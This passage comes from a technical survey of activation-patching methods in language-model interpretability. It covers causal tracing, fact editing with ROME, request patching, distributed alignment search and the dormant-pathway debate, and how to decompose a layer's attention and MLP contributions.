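Another experiment in the same paper did find a transition. Within each row, TabPFN keeps separate vectors for a, b, c and the value to predict. Gupta and colleagues corrupted b in 512 rows, then restored the attention output for one of these vectors at a time, in all rows at once. Restoring b gave more than 100% recovery in layers 0 to 4. Restoring the vector for the predicted value had almost no effect in the early layers, but it overtook b by layer 13 and reached about 100% at layer 17, the last of the model's 18 layers. In a second task, where the target was the square of the sum of 50 numbers, restoring any single vector recovered almost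 nothing at any layer.

They also restored the entire residual stream at every position after a given layer, and recovery was about 100% at every depth. They interpret this as evidence of a highly distributed representation, but the result would be the same in any model, because the later layers receive only the residual stream and the patch therefore turns the rest of the corrupted run into the clean run.

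### Factual recall in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues' 2022 study of factual recall popularized maps of layers and positions. They applied their noise-based method, causal tracing, to 1,000 statements that the 48-layer GPT-2 XL completed correctly. The probability of the correct answer averaged 27.0% in the clean runs and 8.47% with noise, and they reported an average drop of 18.6 percentage points.

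| Restored activation | Position | Depth of the peak | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, one layer | Last token of the subject | Layer 15 | 8.7 |
| MLP outputs, ten layers | Last token of the subject | Around layer 17 | 6.6 |
| Attention outputs, ten layers | Last token of the subject | Not reported | 1.6 |
| Attention outputs, ten layers | Prediction position | Around layer 32 | About 8.0 |

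They restored ten layers of MLP or attention outputs at once because single ones had almost no effect.

Meng and colleagues distinguished a late site, in the upper layers at the prediction position, from an early site, in the middle layers at the last token of the subject. They called the late site unsurprising, since the model produces its prediction there, and the early site was the discovery. The architecture requires information about the subject to start from the subject's tokens, but it doesn't require the effect to concentrate at the final one or persist into the middle layers.

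They proposed that MLPs in the middle layers recall properties of the subject at its last token, and that attention in higher layers copies this information to the prediction position. To test the role of the MLPs, they restored a vector at the subject's last token while holding the MLP outputs there at their corrupted values. Restoring a vector in the lowest layers then lost its effect, but restoring one in higher layers worked nearly as well as before. The low layers evidently depend on the MLPs above them to turn the name into information the model can use. Holding the attention outputs fixed in the same way produced no comparable change.

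The average map hides differences between prompts. When Meng and colleagues chose the best layer at the subject's last token separately for each prompt, the mean probability rose to 19.5%. This was a gain of about 11 points, compared with a gain of 8.7 points at a fixed layer. Part of the difference comes from picking the highest of many values, but the examples also show real variation. The decisive token was the first word of the name in both "Windows Media Player" and "Madame de Montesson".

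The early site also depends on the use of noise, since its MLP peak nearly vanished when Zhang and Nanda replaced the subject instead.

The general pattern has nonetheless reappeared in other models. Meng and colleagues obtained similar maps for GPT-J, with 28 layers, and GPT-NeoX, with 44. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) confirmed the result for GPT-J, where attention in the earliest layers at the subject's last token also had a strong effect. In the preprint *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) found both sites in two recent conventional language models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and in LLaDA and Dream, which fill in masked tokens and let every position read every other one. Like Meng and colleagues, they call the late site expected and concentrate on the early one. All these experiments used noise, so they don't test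 whether the finding depends on that method.

In GPT-2 XL, the effect at the subject's last token peaks about 17 layers earlier than the effect of attention at the prediction position. The ten-layer windows blur these depths, and the average mixes many kinds of fact, so the shift between positions could be sharper for individual prompts. Still, these maps show nothing like the one-layer transition Yan found for addition.

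### Locating an effect and choosing where to edit

Meng and colleagues used the early site to decide which weights to change. Their editing method, ROME, alters one matrix in one MLP layer to change that layer's output at the subject's last token. The model then gives a new answer, for example that the Space Needle is in Paris. If causal tracing finds where a model stores a fact, edits should work best in the layers where tracing finds the largest effect.

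*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this prediction on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For each fact, it compared the tracing effect at a layer with the success of an edit at the same layer. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, which ROME uses by default in this model, and close to zero at most other layers. ROME and a related method make their changes within layers 4–9, and the edits worked even though many facts had their strongest tracing effects in other layers.

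The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

Much of the 94.7% probably reflects ROME's failure at the last layer. Its average success was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. ROME changes what an MLP writes at the subject's last token, and after the final layer there is no attention left to carry that change to the prediction position. Because ROME succeeded almost every time at the other layers, tracing had little variation left to explain.

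Hase and colleagues also got this negative result when they fine-tuned one or five layers instead of using ROME, and when they tried other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing effects never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. They explained the most when the task closely imitated causal tracing, with noise on the subject and the true answer as the target.

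Hase and colleagues conclude that the two methods measure different things. Tracing shows where a run carries the information, and editing shows where a change to the weights can alter the answer. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute, so many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so. This fits how the residual stream works, since attention reads the accumulated sum and a large enough addition from any earlier layer can dominate it.

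They also defend part of the original result. Causal tracing drew attention to the subject's last token, and ROME does work better there, on average, than at other tokens. Park and Jo also found that edits to their diffusion models worked best at the subject's last token. Edits still worked well at its first token but were much less effective after the subject, including at the position where the answer appears. A patch at the answer's position eventually controls the answer completely, so control over the answer during a run is a poor guide to where an edit will succeed.

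Later work has looked for better ways of choosing the layer. In the preprint *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) agree that causal tracing and similar methods give poor targets. In Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, updating only the components these methods selected was often no better than updating the whole model. They suspect that methods based on the final output favour components that extract and format an answer, so updating those components leaves the underlying fact in place.

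Guo and colleagues instead selected the MLPs that add facts to the subject's representation. For questions about which sport an athlete plays, they looked for the layers where a probe's accuracy rose quickly. For other facts, they used path patching, which restricts an effect to chosen routes, to find MLPs that act through the components extracting the answer. Edits to these MLPs held up better when the researchers asked the same question in multiple-choice form or retrained the model on some of the removed facts. On this evidence, localisation can help with editing if it targets the step that produces the information rather than the place where the model finally reads it.

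In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) question whether each fact needs its own layer. They compared the best layer for each fact with the single layer that worked best on average, across three models and five datasets. The difference was not statistically significant in five of the 15 comparisons and was usually small in the others. One of the largest gaps was for GPT-2 XL on a dataset of biographies, where average success was 0.89 with individual layers and 0.83 with one fixed layer. A layer chosen by causal tracing reached only 0.69.

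The location that tracing finds can also change with the wording of a prompt. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris appeared at layer 16 with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", at layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and at layer 20 with a third wording. Two prompts about the Space Needle gave layers 18 and 14. These are only a few examples, but they are a reason to repeat any search for a layer with several phrasings before linking that layer to a fact.

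### Answers of several tokens

The guarantee at the last layer covers exactly one token. If the prompt has n tokens, the model predicts the first token of its answer at position n. It then adds that token to the text at position n+1 and predicts the second token there. The probability of an answer with tokens a₁ to aₖ breaks up accordingly:

log P(a₁, …, aₖ | prompt) = log P(a₁ | prompt) + log P(a₂ | prompt, a₁) + … + log P(aₖ | prompt, a₁, …, aₖ₋₁)

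The model computes each term from the final vector at a different position. Patching the last layer at position n therefore gives full recovery for the first term. It has no effect on the second term once a₁ is given, because no attention follows the last layer, so the patched vector cannot reach position n+1. Patching a middle layer at position n can have some effect on the second token, since higher layers at position n+1 attend to position n. But they also attend to all the other prompt tokens, which are still the recipient's.

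Suppose the donor's answer is "Los Angeles", the recipient's is "New York", and each word is one token. A patch at the prediction position makes the model produce "Los". The next word will probably be "Angeles", because "Los" is now in the text and "Angeles" often follows it. A researcher who scores the full answer would record a complete transfer, although the patch may have controlled only the first word.

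A patch can also change only part of a number. If a model writes sums one digit at a time, the recipient's sum is 423 and the donor's is 857, a patch might change the first digit to 8. For the next digit, the model can return to the two numbers in the prompt, which are still the recipient's. The result could be 823, which is neither sum. Yan avoids this by using sums that fit in one token. Yan notes that when an answer takes several tokens, later predictions may depend on earlier positions again, but doesn't test this in the preprint.

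Du and colleagues showed how much can depend on the first token. Their addition model wrote one digit at a time and had memorised wrong sums for some problems, such as 7143 for 3012+2473. When they added the correct first digit to the prompt (5 in this example), the model almost always completed the correct sum, although it had never seen that sum in training. The first digit evidently determined whether the model gave a memorised answer or computed one. They supplied a digit that fitted the problem, so the experiment doesn't show what happens after a patch introduces the first digit of a different sum.

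Park and Jo found a related problem with editing. Their method worked about equally well in ordinary language models and in diffusion models when the new answer was one token long, but with longer answers its success fell much more sharply in the diffusion models. They had optimised the edit with the whole answer masked, while the model later had to work with some of the answer already visible. Including these partly filled states in the optimisation restored much of the lost performance. The usual test set hardly reveals the problem because about 98% of its target answers are a single token in LLaDA's vocabulary, compared with about 17% in the set they adapted for longer answers.

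Two answers that start with the same token can't be compared at the first prediction position. "San Francisco" and "San Diego" both start with "San", so their logit difference there is always zero. The researcher has to add "San" to the end of both prompts and measure at the next position.

For longer answers, a researcher can fix the preceding answer tokens and run a separate sweep at each new prediction position. The transition layer may differ between positions. Predicting a word that nearly always follows the previous one takes little information from the prompt, whereas predicting a later digit may require the model to attend to both numbers again.

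## What the prediction position holds: the question, a location or the answer

Swapping the vector at the prediction position can completely change the model's answer even if the vector doesn't contain the new answer. Suppose two prompts tell the same story about Michael, an architect in Cusco, but the donor asks for the city and the recipient asks for the man's name. If the donor's vector at the last token contains only the instruction to name the city, later attention layers can still find "Cusco" in the recipient's copy of the story. Recovery is then 1, just as it would be if the vector already contained "Cusco".

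### Request patching

Telling these cases apart requires the two stories to differ as well. Variengien and Winsor built each prompt from a context C, such as a story, and a request R, such as a question about it, and they write R(C) for the correct answer. With C1 and R1 in the donor and C2 and R2 in the recipient, a swap at the last token has three likely outcomes. In this example, the donor contains a story about Christopher, a veterinarian in Valencia, and a question about the city. The recipient contains the story about Michael and a question about the main character's name.

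| Model's answer after the swap | In symbols | What the swap transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Michael | R2(C2) | Nothing that affects the answer |
| Cusco | R1(C2) | The donor's question |
| Valencia | R1(C1) | The donor's answer |

"Cusco" is not the right answer to either prompt. The model can reach it only by applying the donor's question to the recipient's story. Variengien and Winsor call this outcome request patching. A recovery score based on "Valencia" and "Michael" would miss it. If the swap lowers the score of "Michael" and leaves the score of "Valencia" low, recovery falls in the middle, as it would if the swap had partly transferred the answer.

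In Pythia-2.8b, which has 32 layers, all three outcomes occur in turn. Swaps before layer 13 leave the recipient's answer at its normal probability. Swaps at layers 15 and 16 make the model answer the donor's question from the recipient's story, as accurately as it answers ordinary prompts. Swaps after layer 27 produce the donor's answer with more than 80% of its normal probability. (The written definitions of the first and last boundaries have the two answers the wrong way round, both in the 2023 preprint and in Variengien and Winsor's version for the ICLR conference in 2025. The figure shows the order given here.)

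Describing this task therefore takes more than one transition layer. The donor's question starts to determine the output at layer 15, and the donor's answer starts to determine it about a dozen layers later. The first change is abrupt, since at layer 14 the model still answers the donor's question no better than chance. Variengien and Winsor doubt that the model works out the question in one layer. They suspect that it does most of this work at the question's tokens, and that attention then moves the result to the last token.

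They repeated the experiment on 18 models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 2 70B, with 15 tasks that included translation, Python code and questions about stories. The model was accurate enough to study in 106 combinations of model and task. In 98 of these, the probability of R1(C2) was at least 70% of the probability that the model normally gives to a correct answer. Each percentage comes from the layer that worked best for that combination, so the results are slightly inflated. The newest models in the study date from 2023.

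The clearest exception is a task with random strings. The prompt lists pairs such as "etmNX:TzgIS" several times, then repeats the first half of a pair, and the model must complete it. Request patching seemed not to work in the large models on this task. Variengien and Winsor suggest, but didn't test, that wide models have enough spare heads to carry out both steps redundantly in overlapping layers. There would then be no layer where the request has arrived but the search hasn't started.

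In most models, request patching worked at an earlier layer for the string task than for the other tasks. Llama 2 70B differed here too, as its best layer was between 39 and 43 for every task. The researchers could not tell whether this came from the model's size or its architecture.

The vector in the middle layers seems to represent the meaning of the question. Swaps also worked between prompts that put the question before the story and prompts that put it after. They worked, too, for facts that the prompt doesn't state, where the context is a country or a person and the request is the property asked for. For example, if the donor asks for the capital of France and the recipient asks which continent Japan is in, the swap should produce "Tokyo". Geva and colleagues similarly found in 2023 that early attention layers bring the relation to the last token and later ones fetch the attribute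 from the subject.

A patched run combines a vector from one prompt with earlier positions from another, so the model might reach R1(C2) by a route it never normally uses. To check this, Variengien and Winsor wrote a third prompt with the recipient's story and the donor's question, which Pythia-2.8b could answer without a patch. The donor's question was about the main character's name, and the recipient's was about the season. After the patch, the model gave the name from the recipient's story an average probability of 0.69 and the season almost none. The heads that retrieved the name behaved much as they did on the third prompt. On average, their attention to the name was 7% lower than on that prompt, and their direct contribution to its score was 11% lower.

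In another run, they left the vector alone and made every head attend to the story as it had on the third prompt. This raised the probability of the name to only 0.14, so the question must control more than where the heads attend. The shortfall came mainly from the late MLPs, which contributed much less than on the third prompt, whereas after request patching they contributed about as much.

### Choosing prompts that separate the hypotheses

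Request patching is one case of a more general test. A hypothesis about the vector names some content z and a rule by which the later layers turn z into an answer:

predicted token = rule(z from the donor, other positions from the recipient)

The researcher needs a pair of prompts for which each hypothesis predicts a different token. Suppose the donor prompt is "Ann lives in Rome. Bob lives in Oslo. Carl lives in Delhi." followed by a question about where Bob lives. The recipient prompt is "Bob lives in Cairo. Ann lives in Lima. Carl lives in Paris." followed by a question about where Carl lives. Both prompts end with "The city is".

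| Content of the donor's vector | Model's answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet that depends on the donor's story or question | Paris |
| The question: where does Bob live? | Cairo |
| The location of the answer: the second city | Lima |
| The answer: Oslo | Oslo |

The order of the names matters because, if Bob came second in both prompts, a vector holding the question and a vector holding the location would lead the model to the same city. Variengien and Winsor set the order of the details separately for each story, so a vector that held only a location would often have led the model to the wrong word. The multiple-choice donors described earlier separate an option's place in the list from its letter in the same way.

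At each layer, the researcher should record the scores of all four cities and how often some other token scores highest. If "Delhi" scored highest, that would fit none of the hypotheses and would suggest that the list of hypotheses is incomplete. If "Cairo" and "Oslo" score highest equally often at one layer, that may only mean that some pairs switch earlier than others.

### Task vectors

A prompt can also convey a request through examples, as "Japan: Tokyo, Peru: Lima, Egypt:" conveys a request for Egypt's capital. Variengien and Winsor cite two studies of such prompts. In 2023, Hendel and colleagues transferred the representation of a simple task, which they called a task vector, by patching residual-stream vectors from prompts with examples into prompts without any. In 2024, Todd and colleagues used causal analysis to identify attention heads that represent functions inferred from examples,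 and used the term "function vectors".

The test above applies here too. If the recipient prompt is only "Italy:", an answer of "Rome" means the patch transferred the task, while "Cairo" means it transferred the donor's answer. Request patching extends the idea to requests written in plain language. It also describes how, in the later layers, the transferred request takes effect through much the same heads as in an ordinary prompt.

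### Patching from a chain of thought

In their preprint *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) moved vectors between two runs of a model on the same question. In the donor run, the model wrote out a solution in steps, or chain of thought. In the recipient run, the model was told to give only the final number. They took the residual stream at one token of the written solution, inserted it at the last token of the recipient prompt, at the same layer it came from, and let the model continue. They tried every token of the solution and every second layer on 1,319 arithmetic word problems.

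| Share of problems | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without steps | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| Correct with steps | 84.6% | 89.2% |
| At least one patch gives the correct answer | 99.5% | 99.7% |

Patches even recovered the correct answer to almost every problem where the written solution was wrong. Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that a single vector often holds enough information to solve the problem.

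The last row should be read cautiously, because it counts a problem as a success if any one of its patches works. In a 32-layer model, a solution of 150 tokens allows about 2,400 attempts. Individual patches in Llama succeeded about 20% of the time in early layers and 30% in later ones. On 100 problems, the researchers replaced the vectors behind successful patches with random ones of the same length, and 20.7% of the patches still gave the correct answer. The content of the vector evidently matters, but a search through thousands of random vectors might also find a success for many problems, and this control doesn't measure how many.

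It is also unclear what the successful patches transfer. Both runs use the same problem, so a correct answer could mean that the vector held the answer, a plan for finding it, or only a tendency to write out steps. That tendency could be enough, because the recipient prompt still contains the problem and a model that starts to reason can solve it from scratch.

Several of the results for Llama fit this last explanation. After the patch, the model was right 62.5% of the time when it wrote a full solution, but when it gave only a number it was right 10.8% of the time, which is barely above its accuracy without a patch. Vectors from the first quarter of the donor's solution worked best, although the model had done little of the calculation by then. Patches from verbs succeeded 41.8% of the time, compared with 13.2% for patches from the numbers being added or multiplied. When the model had enough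 room to write, one fixed combination of token position and layer in the first quarter recovered 80% of the problems.

Some late vectors seem to hold an answer. When the model could write fewer than 25 tokens, vectors from the last quarter of the solution recovered the most problems, although this took a search over at least 50 combinations of position and layer. Taking the vector from a solution to a different problem would help to show whether it holds an answer or mainly switches the model to working in steps. The model would give the other problem's answer in the first case and solve its own problem in the second.

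Mehrafarin and colleagues inserted the vectors at the last token because patches there had the largest effect in a trial on 64 problems. They measured the effect as

effect = (p − p′) / p′

where p is the probability of the model's original answer before the patch and p′ its probability afterwards. A fall from 0.90 to 0.05 gives an effect of 17. At the last token, the effect was large for every type of donor token, which they attribute to this being the most causally sensitive position. The formula takes no account of what replaces the original answer. A large drop in that answer's probability is therefore weak evidence about what the inserted vector contains.

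### Replacing only part of a vector

Swapping the whole vector cannot distinguish between some hypotheses about what it holds, because they predict the same token for every pair of prompts. In Yan's addition experiment, the swap after layer 17 produces the donor's sum whether the vector holds the finished sum or the two numbers still to be added.

Replacing part of the vector could show whether it holds the question or the answer. Suppose the recipient prompt is 123 + 300, the donor prompt is 400 + 457, and a researcher can replace only the part that represents the first number with the donor's. If the later layers still have to add, the model should answer 400 + 300 = 700, which is not the sum in either prompt.

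A variable of this kind need not correspond to a single neuron. It may be spread over many, as a direction in the space of activations. For a direction v of length 1, a recipient vector r and a donor vector d, the patch is

patched vector = r + (v·d − v·r) v

The dot product v·d measures how far d extends along v. The patch sets r's value along v to the donor's and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged. To patch a larger subspace, the researcher does the same for several mutually perpendicular directions.

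The hard part is finding v. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, adjusts v by gradient descent until swaps along it produce the intended answers as reliably as possible.

### The dormant-pathway objection

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) shows that such a search can find a direction that the model doesn't normally use. For a patch to work, the value along v must differ between the prompts, and changing that value must affect the output. But v can meet both conditions by being the sum of a disconnected direction, which varies with the prompt but doesn't affect the output, and a dormant direction, which could affect the output but hardly varies. Patching along v then uses the variation in the disconnected part to push the dormant part to a value that it doesn't take in normal runs.

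They illustrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units. The numbers below follow Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, which flips one sign. The hidden units H1, H2 and H3 hold x, 0 and x, and the output is

y = 2 × H2 + H3

In a normal run, H3 carries the signal, H1 is disconnected and H2 is dormant. The recipient's input is 1 and the donor's is 5.

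| Run | H1 | H2 | H3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Donor | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Recipient with the donor's H3 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Recipient with the donor's H1 and H2 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Recipient patched along H1 + H2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

In the last row, v is (1, 1, 0)/√2. The donor exceeds the recipient by 4/√2 along this direction, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0). H2 becomes 2, a value that no input produces, and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which is the donor's answer, although H3 keeps the recipient's value. Completely replacing H1 and H2 with the donor's values has no effect on the output, because H2 is 0 in both runs.

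Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 small on the task with John and Mary. Heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal at the last token that depends on whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in layers 9 to 11 read it. The layer 8 MLP lies between these two groups of heads but plays no significant part in the known mechanism. The researchers used DAS to look for the signal in this MLP's hidden units and, separately, in the residual stream after layer 8.

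| Patch at the last token | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, all hidden units | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP, DAS direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP, DAS direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream, whole vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream, DAS direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, DAS direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

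A fall of 100% would mean that the model had no preference between the two names on average, and the negative value means that its preference for the correct name grew. The disconnected part of the MLP direction is the part that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero. Removing it eliminates most of the patch's effect, even though it can't influence the output by itself. Removing the part of the residual stream direction that the reading heads' query matrices map to zero made little difference.

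Makelov and colleagues also trained a direction in an MLP with random weights in the same place and added the resulting change to the real MLP's output, which reduced the logit difference even more. A random MLP has learned nothing about names, so such a patch succeeds largely because of the MLP's place between the heads that write the signal and those that read it. They expect the problem to be common because many known mechanisms pass a signal over several layers that don't use it, but their argument for this is only informal.

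The same problem matters for editing facts. In GPT-2 XL, they patched MLPs at the last token of the subject for 40 pairs of facts. Patching along trained directions often changed the answer, but patching all the hidden units had a negligible effect. They also proved that for any such directional patch, some small change to the MLP's output weights, of the kind ROME makes, has the same effect at that token. An edit can therefore activate a dormant pathway through an MLP that doesn't store the fact, which may explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where causal tracing found little effect.

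Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion". (Atticus Geiger is an author of both papers.) They argue that directions with a disconnected part ordinarily result from how networks represent information, and that removing this part is a bad test. In the toy network, even H3 fails this test. The output depends only on the hidden vector's component along the weights (0, 2, 1). The component of H3's direction along these weights is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this shorter vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8.

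The calculation depends on leaving the vector short. If we rescale it to length 1, the patch gives the full output of 5. But the misleading direction H1 + H2 also passes the rescaled test, because its remaining part points along the same weights. Without rescaling, H1 + H2 reaches 2.6, which is better than H3. So the test fails to pick out the right direction in the toy network, with or without rescaling. GPT-2's MLP writes a vector of 768 numbers, so different directions can give different results there. Even so, the comparison with all the hidden units and the experiment with random weights are stronger evidence than the removal test.

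Wu and colleagues also note that the MLP direction changed at most 4.2% of the answers, on a task that GPT-2 small solves about 92% of the time. They interpret this low flip rate as a failure to find any relevant structure. In their own study of another model, Alpaca, the corresponding rate was around 85%. Makelov and colleagues reply in effect that four heads write the position signal and three read it, so a single component can matter without flipping many answers. On that view, a 46.7% fall in the logit difference is large.

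Part of the disagreement is about purpose. Wu and colleagues regard a dormant route as a fact about the network that a good method should be able to discover. That is reasonable if the aim is to learn what interventions can do. But a route that is active only under the patch gives the wrong location if the aim is to find where an ordinary run gets its answer.

Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for directions in the residual stream. All the information from earlier layers at the last token has to pass through this stream, so no copy of the signal can bypass the patch. Swapping the whole residual vector is even safer in one respect, because each direction then takes a value that the donor run produced.

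They also recommend evidence beyond the final answer. They measured what each head and MLP wrote along the residual-stream direction in unpatched runs. Only the heads known to send the position signal wrote different values for the two name orders. The MLP's output along a comparable direction barely depended on name order until they patched the MLP.

A simpler check is to patch the whole component as well and compare the effects. If patching a direction works but patching the whole component has no effect, as in the MLP, the direction probably depends on a dormant route. A small advantage for the direction is weaker evidence of this, because the residual-stream direction also outperformed the whole vector (140.7% versus 123.6%) and passed the other checks.

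## Separating attention from MLP output at one position

Suppose that swapping the residual stream after layer 24 at the prediction position changes the answer, but swapping it after layer 23 does not. Layer 24 receives one vector from layer 23 and adds two more to it, one from attention and one from the MLP. Patching these three parts separately can show which of them accounts for the change. The result also depends on how the rest of the model responds to the patch, so the researcher has to decide in advance which parts may respond.

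### Four patches at the same layer

Let z be the residual stream that enters the layer at the last token, a the attention output there and m the MLP output. The vector that leaves the layer is z + a + m, and each patch replaces some of these terms with their donor values.

| Patch | Vector that leaves the layer |
|---|---|
| Full residual stream | donor z + donor a + donor m |
| Incoming stream alone | donor z + recipient a + recipient m |
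| Attention output alone | recipient z + donor a + recipient m |
| MLP output alone | recipient z + recipient a + donor m |

All earlier positions keep the recipient's vectors, and the later layers run as usual.

The incoming stream is the hardest part to isolate. If the researcher swaps it and lets the model continue, the layer computes new attention and MLP outputs from the donor's vector. To get the second row of the table, the researcher has to save both outputs from the unpatched recipient run and write them back in. Papers often call the incoming stream the skip connection, because it passes around the two sublayers unchanged.

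Swapping the incoming stream and swapping the attention output can produce different answers. Suppose the recipient prompt contains the story about Michael in Cusco, the donor prompt contains the story about Christopher in Valencia and a question about his city, and the heads that look up the city are in layer 20. If the researcher swaps the stream entering layer 20 and lets the layer run, these heads receive the donor's question but attend to the recipient's story, so the model should answer "Cusco". If the researcher swaps layer 20's attention output instead, the model should answer "Valencia", because the heads computed that output from the donor's story.

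None of these patches removes a sublayer's output altogether, as Yan did with late attention in addition.

### Freezing the MLP or letting it respond

In most transformers, the MLP's input includes the attention output from the same layer. An ordinary attention patch therefore changes that input, and the MLP responds with

m* = MLP(Norm(recipient z + donor a))

This output may occur in neither unpatched run. The experiment in the third row of the table rules it out by freezing the MLP, which means overwriting its output with the value from the recipient run.

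Running the patch both ways measures how much of the effect passes through that MLP:

effect through this layer's MLP = effect with a live MLP − effect with a frozen MLP

Suppose attention brings the identity of the Louvre to the last token, and the MLP in the same layer turns it into "Paris". Patching the attention output may then change the answer much more when the MLP is recomputed than when its output is frozen. Patching the MLP output may also work well, because the donor's MLP output already favours "Paris". This would show that the MLP output can change the answer, but the MLP could produce that output only because attention had supplied the landmark.

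Pythia and Falcon run attention and the MLP in parallel, so an attention patch can't change the MLP output in the same layer, and freezing that MLP makes no difference. A comparison between a parallel model and a sequential one should therefore cover at least two adjacent layers. Otherwise, the parallel model may seem to rely less on its MLPs only because the patch can't affect them until the next layer.

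Freezing one MLP still lets all later layers change in response to the patch, so the measured effect includes more than the vector's direct effect on the logits.

### A worked example with a linear readout

In a hypothetical case, the logit difference is a fixed linear function of the vector leaving the layer. It is −3.5 in the recipient run and +3.5 in the donor run, a gap of 7. Replacing the incoming stream raises the logit difference by 5.0, replacing the attention output raises it by 1.2, and replacing the MLP output raises it by 0.8. The researcher freezes the MLP output when patching either of the other two parts.

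| Patch | Logit difference | Recovery | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Full residual stream | +3.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Incoming stream alone | +1.5 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Attention output alone | −2.3 | 0.17 | 0 |
| MLP output alone | −2.7 | 0.11 | 0 |

The three partial recoveries add up to 1, apart from rounding. They show that most of the difference was already present before this layer and that attention and the MLP each added some. The flip column shows only which parts can move the logit difference past zero, which takes a change of more than 3.5. Someone who saw only that column might conclude that this layer's attention and MLP contribute nothing.

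Flips don't add up to a meaningful total either. If the three contributions were 3.0, 2.2 and 1.8, no part could change the answer alone, but the full patch would. Subtracting the flip rates for attention and the MLP from the full flip rate therefore doesn't give the flip rate of the incoming stream. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found flip rates at layer 24 of Qwen3-4B of 90.5% for the full stream and 21.4% each for attention alone and the MLP alone. They infer from these rates that the incoming stream carries most of the signal.

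Letting the MLP respond changes the recoveries too. Suppose 0.6 of the MLP's 0.8 is a response to the attention output and 0.2 to the incoming stream. With a live MLP, the attention patch contributes 1.2 + 0.6 = 1.8, a recovery of 0.26, and the incoming patch contributes 5.2, a recovery of 0.74. Adding the 0.11 from the MLP patch gives 1.11, which exceeds 1 because the sum counts the MLP's contribution twice.

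In a real model, even with a frozen MLP, the recoveries from separate patches usually don't sum to the recovery from patching both, because the later layers aren't linear. Suppose a neuron in a later layer receives a signal u from the incoming stream and a signal v from attention, each 0 in the recipient run and 1 in the donor run. If the neuron adds 4 × max(0, u + v − 1) to the logit difference, patching one signal alone has no effect through this neuron, but patching both contributes 4. If it adds 4 × min(1, u + v), patching either or both contributes 4. These are the AND and OR circuits from earlier, with the parts of one layer as inputs.

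At one layer, a researcher can check for such interactions directly. Three parts give eight combinations. The unpatched run and the four patches in the table cover five of them, so patching the parts two at a time takes only three more runs. The interaction between the incoming stream and attention is then

interaction = recovery (both) − recovery (incoming stream) − recovery (attention)

This check becomes impossible for a whole model, because a model with 32 layers has 64 sublayer outputs, which give 2⁶⁴ combinations. Wiegreffe and colleagues acknowledge that patching one state at a time keeps the computation manageable but assumes some independence between components.

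### Layer 24 in the multiple-choice task

Their multiple-choice study, which first appeared in 2024 and then at ICLR in 2025, gives a clear example of an effect that passes through attention. They tested Olmo 0724 7B Instruct on three sets of questions with four lettered options. One set had colour questions like the one about corn, in which the prompt already states the colour. The other two were samples of 1,000 questions each from HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most plausible continuation of a text, and MMLU, which is largely exam questions.

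The colour questions separate knowledge of the answer from the ability to connect it to a letter. Every model in the study could copy the stated colour perfectly when the question had no lettered options, so any errors after the options were added came from the format. During training, the base version of Olmo 7B scored close to chance on these questions after 80,000 steps and almost perfectly after 100,000, while still doing poorly on the harder sets.

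In their patching experiments, Wiegreffe and colleagues moved the right option to a different place in the donor prompt and swapped in its residual stream at the last token. Swaps before layer 24 slightly changed the letters' scores but not the model's choice. A swap at layer 24 changed the choice, and later layers did not reverse it.

They then patched the attention and MLP outputs separately on HellaSwag. The attention output at layer 24 carried most of the effect, and no MLP output had a comparable effect. On part of the dataset, they also patched each of the 32 heads per layer in layers 22 to 31, and one head accounted for the effect at layer 24. Parameter count doesn't explain why attention mattered more, because a layer's attention sublayer has about 67 million parameters and its MLP about 135 million.

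The 2024 version attributed the choice of letter to "a single middle layer", while the 2025 version refers to a few middle layers. In Olmo, layers 22 and 23 also had a small effect on HellaSwag, and each model tested had one to three key layers. These layers differed even between models of similar size, so the layer 24 finding in Olmo does not give a general location for multiple-choice answers.

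Layer 29 has a different role. When the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, the middle layers of Olmo first favoured A, B, C and D, although none of these was an option. The model switched abruptly to the letters in the prompt at layer 29, which also stood out in swaps from such prompts. Qwen 2.5 1.5B made a similar switch at layer 23.

Layer 29 was also a key layer when the donor prompt used the letters A to D and the recipient prompt used the numbers 1 to 4. Yet in ordinary runs on numbered prompts, the model gave A, B, C and D only negligible probabilities, so the late step can't be only a correction of a wrong first guess. The result fits better with the earlier explanation that layer 24 determines the position of the right option and layer 29 supplies its symbol. If so, the head in layer 24 may write something other than a letter.

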